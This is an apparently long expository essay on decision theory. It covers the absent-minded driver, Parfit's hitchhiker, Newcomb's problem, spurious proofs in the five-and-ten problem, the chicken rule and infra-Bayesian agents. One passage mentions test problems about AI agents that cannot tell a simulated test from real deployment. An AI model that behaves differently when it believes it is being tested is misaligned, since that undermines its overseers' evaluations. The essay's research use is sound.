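Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two agents, either of whom might be at the first intersection. Their game has a solution in which one always exits and the other always continues. They get 0 if the one who exits comes first and 4 if the one who continues comes first. Each order is equally likely, so they average 2. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the driver in the original problem can't achieve this, because he would have to put "exit" in one gap and "continue" in the other without knowing which gap was which.

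Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They hold that a driver at one intersection determines only what he does there, and should take his behaviour at the other as given. Suppose his plan is to continue with probability *p*, and he considers a single departure from it. He always reaches the first intersection, and reaches the second with probability *p*. Counting each intersection by how often he reaches it,

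- continuing is worth (4 − 3*p*) + *p* = 4 − 2*p*, and
- exiting is worth 0 + 4*p* = 4*p*.

These are equal when *p* = 2/3, so a driver who follows the best plan has no reason to depart from it. Here, changing one gap at a time gives the same answer as changing both together.

Dai points out that a choice can satisfy Aumann and colleagues' standard without being the best plan. Suppose that exiting at the first intersection is worth 1, exiting at the second is worth 0, and passing both is worth 4. *D*("continue") is 4 and *D*("exit") is 1, so the driver should continue. But a driver who always exits and considers continuing just this once expects to exit at the next intersection and get 0, so he keeps exiting and gets 1.

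Piccione and Rubinstein don't accept that the driver must treat his other action as fixed. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" leads someone to believe that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. The question seems fair, since the driver can't tell the two occasions apart.

There is another way to get the wrong number, which is to work out the odds of being at each intersection first. Say the driver at an intersection thinks he is at the first with probability α. His expected payoff from continuing with probability *p* is then

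α(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3*p*).

Over many trips, he reaches the first intersection every time and the second on a fraction *p* of them, so a natural value for α is 1/(1 + *p*). If he keeps α fixed while looking for a better *p*, the only plan he won't want to change is to continue with probability 4/9.

But α was calculated from his decision, so keeping it fixed leaves part of the decision in the description. This is similar to leaving the forecast at "pay" while changing what the hitchhiker does in town.

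A commenter on Dai's post let α change along with *p*. The formula becomes (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest at about 0.53. That isn't right either, because it counts a trip through both intersections twice although the driver gets paid for it once. Putting each answer into *D* shows what it would really earn:

| Method | Probability of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Keep α fixed | 4/9 | 1.19 |
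| Let α vary, counting long trips twice | about 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Fill both gaps in *D* | 2/3 | 1.33 |

*D* gives the best average without using α. Dai said in the comments that a method which never works out the probability of being at the first intersection doesn't seem very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe. Piccione and Rubinstein thought there were several reasonable ways to analyse the problem, and after reading all the replies they remained "confused about its resolution". Everyone agrees that a driver who continues with probability 2/3 averages the most per trip, but they disagree about whether that settles what he should do at an intersection.

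In bigger problems, choosing the best *D*(*a*) can be very hard even when *D* is known. Tewolde and colleagues explain that finding the best strategy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard, so no known fast method works for every large case. They tried a commercial solver designed to find the true optimum, and it failed on all but tiny problems. For larger problems, they look instead for strategies that the agent couldn't improve by departing from them on a single occasion. They use this one-gap-at-a-time standard because it takes less computation. One family of their test problems concerns AI agents that can't tell a simulated test from real use, so one decision covers both.

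### Decisions that settle which instances exist

The hitchhiker's decision determines whether any instance of her ever reaches town. AlephNeil notes a similar feature in the absent-minded driver, whose choice determines how many times he has to choose.

The procedure begins by removing every instance of the agent, which may seem awkward if the town might never contain one.

You remove the agent from the description. The text of `D` has two places for *x* whichever way the program runs. If *x* is "refuse", the program finishes before it reaches the second place, so it never uses the value there.

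A more extreme example appeared in a comment on Less Wrong. There are five rooms, numbered 1 to 5. Any copy of the agent in a room writes a whole number on a blackboard, and all copies write the same number. A room is occupied only if its own number differs from the number written by at most 1. To give the agent something to aim for, suppose that each occupied room earns it $10. Then *D*(*n*) is 10 times the number of rooms within 1 of *n*:

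| Number written | Occupied rooms | *D*(*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | $20 |
| 3 | 2, 3 and 4 | $30 |
| 6 | 5 | $10 |
| 7 | none | $0 |

Anyone can fill in this table without deciding who is in which room. A copy in room 2 who reasoned from her own position would have trouble, because nobody would be in room 2 if the agent's decision were 7. She therefore can't use her presence there to conclude that at least one room is occupied whatever she writes.

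So the agent can't, in general, ask which option is best for the instance making the decision, because under some options that instance doesn't exist. *D* scores the whole situation, including versions in which the agent never appears. The comment that describes the rooms suggests that the agent should think of itself as the algorithm its instances run, rather than as any one instance. This is a fairly strange way to think of oneself, and it may not feel natural to a person standing in town with money in her pocket.

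### What kind of hitchhiker defects twice?

Leong's remaining objection concerned the meaning of the losing option. In his pairs of simulated and actual decisions, refusing is "defect, defect". He argued that we'll eventually want to connect these pairs to the real world and say exactly what kind of hitchhiker "defect, defect" describes.

She never gets to town, so she never actually defects there. Leong added that the counterfactuals of timeless decision theory don't help, because they amount to the same pairs that need explaining.

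Leong answers this by reading the second "defect" as the hitchhiker's response to the input "town". The pair then describes a possible hitchhiker, who is sitting in the desert with a program that returns "refuse" when given "town".

Nesov explained in the comments on *A Short Note on UDT* why he would keep the impossible town. He thought that people usually understand the desert and the town as separate scenes, and that we can set up either one regardless of what anybody decides in the other. He conceded that theories built on dependences, including UDT and functional decision theory, don't make sense of an impossible scene by themselves. You have to accept the scene before you can look for the agent in it.

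The calculation in the removal procedure doesn't need either answer. *D*("refuse") contains no hitchhiker, only the word "refuse" in two places, one of which the program never reaches. Asking which hitchhiker it describes means putting an agent back, and a great many would fit. One might refuse out of habit, another after an hour of careful thought. Each gives −1,000,000 because each returns "refuse" on "town".

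A commenter on *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* proposed filling the gaps with whole agents instead of options. The world becomes a function of an agent *X*, and the real agent works out what the best possible *X* would do and does the same. The hitchhiker makes the same choice either way. The difference would matter if the driver cared about something other than her response. For example, he might give lifts only to people whose code fits on one page, and filling the gap with the word "pay" would give him no code to measure.

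Writing *W* is a separate step that comes before removing the agent. The hitchhiker's program begins by calling `hitchhiker("town")`, so whoever writes it must already have decided what the driver examines. Leong's answer is one way to decide this.

The driver could also use Nesov's separate scenes by building a model of the town, putting her in it, and seeing whether she pays. If she is a program, the model has to supply sights and memories to her, so he is still looking at how she responds to an input.

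The input might not be the same, though. Leong's hitchhiker receives a plain report that she has arrived. Nesov's also remembers that the driver expected her not to pay and drove off without her. A hitchhiker could easily pay in response to the first input and refuse in response to the second, because she owes nothing to a man who abandoned her. She gets −50 if the driver checks her response to the first, but stays in the desert if he checks her response to the second. *D* gives the right score in both cases, but only once someone specifies which input he uses.

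## Leaving the agent in and reasoning from a false premise

To remove an agent from a world program, you first have to find it there. In 2010 Slepnev described an agent that doesn't need this step. It leaves the world program whole and looks for proofs of statements such as "if `agent()` returns "both", then `world()` returns 1,000". The agent will give only one answer, so every other answer it considers is a false premise. The statements are still useful as long as the agent can't prove which premises are false.

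### Searching for proofs

The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) can read the source code of both `world()` and `agent()`. It goes through every proof up to a fixed length and collects those that establish a statement of the form

`agent()` = *a* implies `world()` = *u*.

It then finds the largest *u* in its collection and returns the *a* that goes with it.

A proof here is a series of steps that a computer can check, starting from fixed axioms. These are usually Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs as numbers, so these axioms are strong enough to prove facts about what programs return.

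In Newcomb's problem, two statements are easy to prove:

- If `agent()` returns "one", then `world()` returns 1,000,000.
- If `agent()` returns "both", then `world()` returns 1,000.

Both statements follow from the code of `world()` alone, so the agent doesn't have to examine its own code. It picks the larger payoff and takes one box. That makes the one-box premise true, so `world()` returns 1,000,000. The two-box statement is true only because its premise is false. The agent never relies on a statement like that, because it always acts on the statement with the highest payoff, and acting on a statement makes its premise true.

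Although a false premise implies everything, the agent could prove that taking both boxes pays a billion only if Peano arithmetic proved something false. If the agent found such a proof, it would take both boxes, because a billion would be the highest payoff in its collection. The premise would then be true, and `world()` would have to return a billion, which it can't.

*Controlling Constant Programs* describes the result as "consequences appear consistent". Suppose the agent proved that taking both boxes pays 1,000 and also that it pays 2,000. A program has only one output, so the agent could then prove that it doesn't take both boxes. A few more steps would prove that taking both pays a billion, which we have just seen it can't prove. Each option therefore has a single provable payoff and looks to the agent like a possible world, even though a world in which a one-boxer's `world()` returns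 1,000 is impossible. Nesov concludes that a problem statement doesn't have to describe these alternative worlds, because the agent can recover them from the code of the actual one.

A reader of Slepnev's post asked why the agent can't follow this argument itself, conclude that it will take one box, and then derive nonsense about taking both. It can't because the argument assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. We can use that assumption when we reason about the agent, but the agent can't use it in its proofs.

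It matters that the agent uses proofs and not just true statements. Another reader gave an example in which `world()` returns 1000 if the agent chooses option 1 and 5 if it chooses option 2. Suppose a faulty "mathematical intuition" makes the agent 99% sure that option 1 returns 1 and that option 2 returns 5. The agent chooses option 2 and gets 5. Both statements it believed are now true, the one about option 1 because its premise, that the agent chooses option 1, is false. Checking whether the agent's beliefs are true therefore wouldn't reveal the fault. Slepnev replied that such a module can be both completely truthful and evil.

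### What proof search adds to trying constants

A commenter asked Slepnev what this approach offers over substituting each option for every call to `agent()`, much as the removal procedure does. Slepnev answered, "Admittedly, not much", but gave one advantage. If `world()` calls a different program, `agent2()`, that provably returns the same value as `agent()`, the proof-searching agent will detect that the values match.

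So if the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs `agent2()`, the agent can prove that the two programs agree and then derive the usual payoffs, without being told that the predictor contains a disguised copy of the agent.

Slepnev called the algorithm "completely impractical" and said its main purpose was to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider its alternatives. It also works only for suppositions about the agent itself. If agent A supposes that agent B does something B won't do, nothing A does can make that premise true. A may well be able to prove the premise false, and then any conclusion follows from it.

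### How an agent can talk itself out of $10

The method fails if the agent acts on a misleading proof before it finds the right one. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent may take either a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about how much money it gets. The world program pays the amount the agent takes.

*Embedded Agency* gives this agent a slightly different algorithm from Slepnev's. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking $5 pays *x* and taking $10 pays *y*, where *x* is larger than *y*. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent takes the $5, even though the $10 note is obviously worth more.

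The explanation uses Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. For any statement P, if Peano arithmetic proves "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it also proves P. So it proves the quoted claim only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because the claim seems harmless, and one might expect to be able to prove it for every P.

Now let P be the statement "If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0."

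1. Suppose that P has a proof the agent can reach.
2. The agent finds a proof that $5 pays more, so it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is true in the empty way.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true.
6. This reasoning uses only the code of the agent and the world, so Peano arithmetic can reproduce it.
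7. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
8. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true. "If it takes $10, it gets $0" is a spurious counterfactual, which the agent can prove only because it won't take the $10. Searching longer doesn't help, because it makes the agent more likely to reach the proof.

Löb's theorem in its usual form puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real agent has to stop searching at some point. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld explains that Andrew Critch has proved a version for searches of limited length, so limiting the search does not by itself remove the problem.

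### When the misleading proof comes first

*Embedded Agency* admits to cheating a little, because its agent takes $10 by default and acts only on proofs that favour $5. A fairer agent would act on the first proof that compares the two notes, whichever note the proof favours. If this agent tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the natural proof, which derives the payoffs directly from the world program, is very short.

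The natural proof isn't always so short. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (writing as cousin_it, 2012) considers a world program that does a long, complicated calculation before it pays the $10. The natural proof has to follow that calculation, while the spurious one can ignore it and stays about the same length. An agent that tries short proofs first may then find the spurious proof and take the $5. If the calculation ended by paying $0 instead of $10, the same agent would be right to take the $5, but for a bad reason.

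The 2010 algorithm doesn't stop at the first proof, so it takes the $10 if its length limit is high enough to reach the natural proofs. But with a lower limit, it could find only the spurious claim about the $10. Slepnev later called the limit a "magic constant", because nothing in the world program determines what it should be.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly when an agent of this kind goes wrong. For each action, his agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The agent can prove facts about its own search order, which it needs in order to get from "this has a proof" to "this is the proof I will find". For the five-and-ten problem, with ties going to the $10, his theorem gives these results:

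| First payoff tried for $5 | First payoff tried for $10 | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 0 | $10 |
| any | 10 | $10 |

In the top row, a proof that the agent rejects the $10 would lead the agent to assign the $10 a payoff of 0 and therefore reject it. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. In the middle row, the agent correctly takes the $10, but only after proving that taking the $5 would have a payoff of 0.

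*Embedded Agency* argues that uncertainty doesn't necessarily prevent this problem. No real machine can be sure that its hardware will do what its code says, but an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the same way within that 95%. A stronger measure is to make the agent take every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what each one actually leads to.

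This works for banknotes but not for reputations. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can tell what kind of person she is. A single theft may do her little harm if the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it. But if she concludes that stealing is worthwhile and makes a habit of it, nobody will hire her.

Newcomb's problem gives a numerical example of the same difficulty. Suppose a one-boxer takes both boxes once at random, and the predictor's copy of her doesn't make the same random choice. She gets $1,001,000 and concludes that taking both boxes is better. To prevent this, every copy of the agent would have to make the same random choice. cousin_it objects that arranging this "amounts to explicitly pointing out all copies of the agent", which the removal procedure also requires.

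### Doing whatever you can prove you won't do

Nesov found a different fix, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) gives a full version of it. The agent uses a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, and a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof stops only if it finds one, so the agent can use the oracle to check whether a statement has a proof of any length, without having to choose a length limit.

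The agent then follows three rules:

1. If S proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff that S proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the opening rule playing "chicken with the universe", and it is now usually known as the chicken rule. The agent never has to use it if S is sound, meaning that everything S proves is true. If S proved that the agent won't take an action, the agent would take it, and S would have proved something false.

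For Newcomb's problem, Slepnev shows that this agent takes one box by proving two lemmas.

**Lemma 1.** S proves that taking one box pays 1,000,000 and that taking both pays 1,000. As before, the proof uses the code of the world program without examining the agent.

**Lemma 2.** S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose, for example, that S also proved that taking one box pays 42. A program can't return both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The chicken rule would then make the agent take one box, so S would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do.

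The agent therefore finds exactly one payoff for each action, and each payoff is the sensible one. The agent does what Lemma 2 predicts, but it can't prove the lemma in S, because the argument relies on S being sound.

The chicken rule also breaks the argument for taking $5. Suppose S proved that taking the $10 note pays $0. S can also prove from the world program that taking it pays $10, so S would prove that the agent doesn't take it. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it. Since a proof that the $10 note pays $0 no longer leads the agent to take the $5, the argument can't apply Löb's theorem.

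Trying the highest possible payoff first for every action has much the same effect. If S proved that the agent won't take the $10, it would also prove that taking the $10 pays the maximum, since a false premise implies anything, so the agent would have no reason to reject the $10. Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only search order that guarantees the best result for his class of agents whatever the actions pay. The proof-based version of UDT in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* uses this order. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical opponent, with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, it first looks for an action that provably pays 3 and finds none. It then finds that cooperating provably pays 2, so it cooperates.

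In 2023, *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* independently proposed the chicken rule in a version that doesn't need an oracle. The agent searches through longer and longer proofs until it finds a payoff for each option. If it proves that it will reject an option, it immediately takes that option. So if the shortest proof of an option's payoff has length *n*, there is no proof of length *n* or less that the agent rejects that option. This rules out the usual spurious proofs, which begin by proving that the agent won't do something. It doesn't rule out every shorter spurious proof, since some might work differently. In the post's version for people, anyone who concludes that she definitely wouldn't jump into the lake has to jump in.

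### Where the repaired agent still fails

The agent needs a provable payoff for every action. If it can't find one, Slepnev's instructions are to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". A reader proposed assigning a payoff of 0 to any action without a provable one. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program, but didn't want to call the result optimal. *Two Attempts* adds that the method has trouble whenever the outcome depends partly on chance, because there may be no proof that an action leads to any particular payoff.

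Proofs are often missing in games between different players. In 2012, Slepnev considered the prisoner's dilemma trivial when the players have the same code and payoffs, and moderately difficult when their code differs. For players with different payoffs, he saw "no foothold at all".

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) made progress on players with different code by studying programs that can read each other's code. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. If two of these programs meet and there is a proof that both cooperate, then each can prove that the other cooperates, so both do. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. The theorem that cost the agent $5 makes these programs cooperate, even if one programmer uses different spacing or writes the instructions in another order.

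But someone has to decide what the programs should try to prove. Oesterheld points out in the AXRP episode that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels to these programs. If each program defects when it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates, the same argument makes both defect. A programmer who already knows that cooperation is the good outcome can choose the right version, but the agent was supposed to find the good outcome itself. Oesterheld also wonders how many real programs would allow such proofs.

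The chicken rule protects only an agent that follows it. *Two Attempts* gives an example in which proof-based UDT must find the best action for a program that always returns Low. The options High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The program provably never returns Med, so "if it returns Med, it gets 3" can be proved. If UDT considers Med before High, it wrongly reports that Med is best, a mistake the removal procedure avoids.

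Benson-Tilsen is uneasy about the rule because the agent deliberately prevents itself from knowing what it will do. It isn't clear that an agent able to edit its own code would keep such a rule. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities instead of proofs. In the obvious version, the agent takes any action to which it assigns probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number.

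### Making a contradiction infinitely good

Another approach keeps the contradictory possibilities but prevents them from ever affecting the choice. It comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel for agents in a world too complicated for them to model fully. A hypothesis here is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set.

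Kosoy explained how this applies to predictors in a 2021 interview on AXRP. The agent assumes that the predictor may predict anything at all. It also assumes that if it ever proves the predictor wrong, it will receive infinite utility. This sounds absurd, but it fits everything the agent will ever see, since the predictor is never wrong. In Newcomb's problem the payoffs become:

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
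|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A false prediction gives an infinite reward, so it is never the worst case. The agent therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. The infinite reward no longer looks like a trick in a later version, where the agent represents an impossible event by an empty set of distributions. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by the usual mathematical convention.

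According to a discussion of *Infra-Bayesianism distillation*, the infra-Bayesian agent behaves in Newcomb's problem like an evidential decision theorist who assigns zero probability to a wrong prediction. In counterfactual mugging, however, the infra-Bayesian agent pays and the evidential decision theorist refuses.

The method works only if a wrong prediction can be discovered. Kosoy's example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes when it sees that the main box is full, it leaves that box empty. The agent then never faces a full box, so the error is never discovered.

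Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure when the driver is perfect:

| | Driver predicts payment | Driver predicts refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in town | −50 | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Refuse in town | infinite | −1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |

If the driver wrongly predicts that the hitchhiker will refuse to pay, he leaves her in the desert, where nothing can prove him wrong. Paying and refusing therefore have the same worst case, so she has no reason to choose paying. A driver who gave everyone a lift 1 time in 10,000 would solve this, because a hitchhiker who pays would then have some chance of proving him wrong. But Leong refused to change the problem in this way.

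### Later attempts

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. It offers two logics in which Löb's theorem can't be derived. An agent using one of them couldn't reason its way to the $5 as described above. But if it learned in some other way that it won't take the $10, it could still infer anything from the premise that it does.

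*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* places the mistake earlier, in letting the agent infer an option's value from the fact that it chose that option. The removal procedure prevents this inference by deleting the choice before scoring the options.

Meulemans and colleagues return to stating openly how the agents' policies depend on one another. Judging whether an agent's behaviour is optimal requires a method, agreed on in advance, for working out what would happen if that agent behaved differently. Classical game theory assumes that the other players would carry on as before. When the dependences are written down instead, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Somebody has to supply these dependences, but the agents don't have to prove anything from a false premise.

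### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the agent | The location of every instance of the agent | A missed instance leaves part of the decision in the description |
| Proof search with a length limit | The code of the agent and the world, and a limit that reaches the natural proofs | Misleading proofs can be shorter than natural ones |
| Proof search with a halting oracle and the chicken rule | A sound formal system and a provable payoff for every action | Chance, unprovable payoffs, and judging other programs' choices |
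| Infinite reward for proving a predictor wrong | Some chance that a wrong prediction comes to light | Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect driver |

The five-and-ten problem is trivial for the removal procedure. With the agent removed, the world program is *D*(*x*) = *x*, so *D*(5) is 5 and *D*(10) is 10. The two scores are equally meaningful, whereas in proof search only the statement about the chosen action has to describe something real. A reader of Slepnev's 2010 post observed that a proof about an untaken action has no clear meaning beyond its role in the algorithm.

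Proof search does better when it isn't obvious where the agent is. Nesov first hoped that the chicken rule would give a general way to build consistent alternative worlds, then noticed that replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S can't analyse would do the same. But anyone who can find every instance of the agent to replace it has "already solved the problem". *Embedded Agency* similarly says that dividing the world into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent" is most of the work.

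A commenter on cousin_it's post suggested combining the two methods. The agent would use a theorem prover only to recognise disguised copies of itself and label them all with the same symbol. It would treat that symbol as a black box and choose the best value for it, without using what it knows about its own code. The agent would never have to reason from a false premise, but it would get the wrong answer if the prover missed a copy.

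## Finding every place where the agent's decision matters

In Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, the two instances of the agent are easy to find because both are calls to `agent()`. Most predictors are harder to spot. A psychologist with a questionnaire may forecast someone's choice very well without using anything like that person's own reasoning. If the removal procedure misses the psychologist's forecast, part of the decision stays in the description and the scores are wrong.

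### A predictor with different code

*Controlling Constant Programs* has a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs a program of its own. With the names changed as before, it is:

```
def world2():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == "both" else 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() == "both" else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

`agent2()` always returns what `agent()` returns, but its code may look completely different. Someone who searches `world2()` for the agent's code finds it only in the line about the extra $1,000. If she removes it only there, taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. An agent that reasoned this way would take both, `agent2()` would also return "both", and the agent would end up with $1,000.

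Nesov added in the comments that the line for the agent's own action could also call a lookalike, `agent3()`. The agent's code would then appear nowhere in the world program, so a search for it would find nothing to remove.

A third program shows how a problem statement can mislead:

```
def world3(action):
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == "both" else 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if action == "both" else 0
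    return opaque + extra
```

`world3` takes the agent's output as the parameter `action`. Running `world3(agent())` gives the same result as running `world2()`, so this is the same problem. The prediction depends on the agent's decision just as much as `action` does, but a reader who sees the parameter can easily think that the agent decides only `action`. Nesov calls this tendency "explicit dependence bias". To avoid it, he suggests substituting `agent()` for the parameter, ignoring where the substitution was made, and working out from scratch how the result depends on the agent.

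Nesov objects to letting whoever wrote down the problem supply the parameter. He can't be objecting to parameters as such, because the removal procedure also produces a program with one.

Nesov called this kind of influence "ambient control", because the agent affects the world through any part of it whose behaviour follows from facts about the agent's decision. "A priori, the agent is nowhere and everywhere", he wrote, and part of the agent's work is to find out how it exerts its control. Yudkowsky had already suggested that a decision could act through more points than the agent's actual location, which led people to look for the right set of links to write into the problem statement. Nesov instead wanted the agent to work out the links from its own definition and the world's.

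### Why the equivalence check doesn't fix the gaps

The removal procedure includes a check that putting the agent back restores the original result, so that *D*(*A*) is equivalent to *W*. This check can't tell us where the gaps belong. Suppose that the agent takes one box, so `world2()` returns 1,000,000. There are four ways to cut the program:

| Removed from `world2()` | *D*("one") | *D*("both") | Better option |
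|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Neither |
| The action only | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | Both boxes |
| The prediction only | 1,000,000 | 0 | One box |
| The action and the prediction | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | One box |

All four versions of *D* pass, because the agent returns "one" and each version gives 1,000,000 for "one". Their scores for "both" are the four payoffs in the original table for Newcomb's problem, so choosing what to remove means choosing which payoff to compare with 1,000,000.

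The check constrains *D* only at the option the agent actually takes. If there are ten options, the other nine scores could be anything. A *D* that gave −5 for taking both boxes would also pass, even though dividing up `world2()` could never produce it.

Cutting out only the action is an especially awkward mistake, because an agent that takes both boxes would never discover it. The prediction for her stays at "both", so she calculates *D*("one") = 0 and *D*("both") = 1,000. She then takes both boxes and gets $1,000, as she calculated.

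Nesov had a stricter condition in 2010. The agent has to prove that *D*(`agent()`) equals the world's output, and it has to do so before it knows what `agent()` returns. Only the last row of the table survives this:

- With nothing removed, the agent would have to prove that `world2()` returns 1,000,000. This is true only because it takes one box, which it doesn't know yet.
- With only the action removed, it would have to prove that the prediction is "one". Since the prediction matches its decision, that again means proving what it will do.
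- With only the prediction removed, it would have to prove that it won't collect the extra $1,000, and so that it takes one box.
- With both removed, it has to prove only that `agent2()` and `agent()` agree, whatever they return.

Nesov also argued that at most one version of *D* can meet this condition. If two versions met it but gave different scores for taking both boxes, the agent could prove two conflicting payoffs for that option. It could then prove that it won't take both boxes, which an agent normally can't do before it decides.

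The agent's ignorance of its own decision keeps the description free of contradiction, and it also prevents the agent from proving that the wrong versions of *D* are equivalent to the world. If the agent learned too early that it would take one box, it could prove that the prediction is "one", and taking both boxes would then seem to be worth $1,001,000.

The drawback of the stricter condition is that the agent must prove that `agent2()` and `agent()` agree. Whether it can do that depends on what kind of agreement we require.

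### Four tests for being an instance

The narrowest test is to look for the same code. It finds exact copies, but renaming one variable is enough to defeat it.

A looser test accepts any program that rewrites to the same term. Nesov told Leong that this is what he meant by equivalence. We could go further and accept any program that provably has the same output as the agent, or even any program that has the same output, whether or not anyone can prove it.

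Leong asked Nesov which of these last two he had in mind, and Nesov wasn't sure how they differed. For many agents, there is no difference. If two programs take no input and both eventually stop, anyone can run them and compare the answers. If the answers match, the record of the two runs proves that the programs agree and also shows that both rewrite to the same term.

The tests can give different results when the decision is a policy with infinitely many possible inputs. For example, under the usual definition of addition, which works through the second number one step at a time, *n* + 0 rewrites to *n* immediately, but 0 + *n* doesn't simplify until *n* has a specific value. Induction proves that the two functions are equal, even though they don't reduce to the same term.

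Two policies can also agree on every input even though Peano arithmetic can't prove that they do. For example, suppose one policy always returns "one", and the other returns "one" unless its input encodes a proof in Peano arithmetic that 0 = 1, in which case it returns "both". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such input exists, so the policies never differ. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that they never differ, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

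### The piece of paper

These tests can miss disguised instances of the agent, but they can also count things that are not instances. Nesov told Leong that requiring complete equivalence is probably too strict, but also not strict enough. By that standard, an agent is equivalent to a piece of paper that happens to have the agent's decision written on it.

If `agent()` evaluates to "one", then rewriting treats `agent()` and the word "one" as equivalent terms, just as it does 2 + 3 and 5. Every slip of paper in the world with "one" written on it then counts as an instance of the agent.

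The mistake can leave the agent worse off and still look correct afterwards. Suppose an agent chooses between tea, worth 10, and coffee, worth 12. The agent also gets a bonus of 5 if a slip printed years ago says "tea", and it does.

```
def world():
    slip  = "tea"
    drink = 10 if agent() == "tea" else 12
    bonus = 5 if slip == "tea" else 0
    return drink + bonus
```

| Removed from `world()` | *D*("tea") | *D*("coffee") |
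|---|---|---|
| The agent's choice | 15 | 17 |
| The agent's choice and the slip | 15 | 12 |

The agent should order coffee, since the bonus is safe either way. But an agent that treats the slip as an instance of itself compares 15 for tea with 12 for coffee and orders tea. The slip then passes the test of having the same actual output as the agent, and the agent gets the 15 it calculated. If the agent had ordered coffee, the slip would have failed the test.

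Nesov suggested to Leong that how you prove the equivalence should affect the resulting dependence. One way to understand this is to compare two proofs. You prove that the slip matches the agent by working out that the agent returns "tea" and then reading "tea" on the slip. This proof uses the decision, so it fails once you replace the decision with "coffee". If `agent2()` is a translation of `agent()` into another programming language, you can compare them line by line and prove that they return the same thing without finding out what it is. That proof still holds whichever option you put in the gaps.

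So a sensible test would accept a process as an instance only if someone can show that it matches the agent without first working out the decision. That excludes the slip for any agent that hasn't yet decided. "Without working out the decision" is much harder to define precisely, because a long proof can establish the decision indirectly. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed a similar rule, which would reject a claim of the form "if P, then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to disprove P. The reply was that someone could tamper with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and so lead an agent using the rule into traps like the five-and-ten problem.

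### Programs that share part of the decision

All four tests give a yes-or-no answer, but a program can depend on the agent's decision without being equivalent to it. Dai gives two examples in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. One program returns only the first bit of the agent's output, and another matches the agent's output on some inputs but not others.

Suppose an agent returns two bits, and a predictor fills a box with $1,000,000 if it forecasts that the first bit will be 1. Returning 1 as the first bit costs the agent $10. The predictor's program returns only one bit, so it isn't equivalent to the agent. If we leave the program in the description as a fixed fact for that reason, setting the first bit to 1 seems to do nothing except cost $10, so the agent sets it to 0 and loses the million. The correct *D*(*x*) replaces the predictor with the first bit of *x*.

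Agreement on only some inputs is less of a problem when the decision is a policy. If *f* is the hitchhiker's policy, the gap for the driver's forecast can contain only *f*("town"), so the driver doesn't need to predict what she does on any other input.

Some links also depend partly on chance. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

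- Cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- Defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

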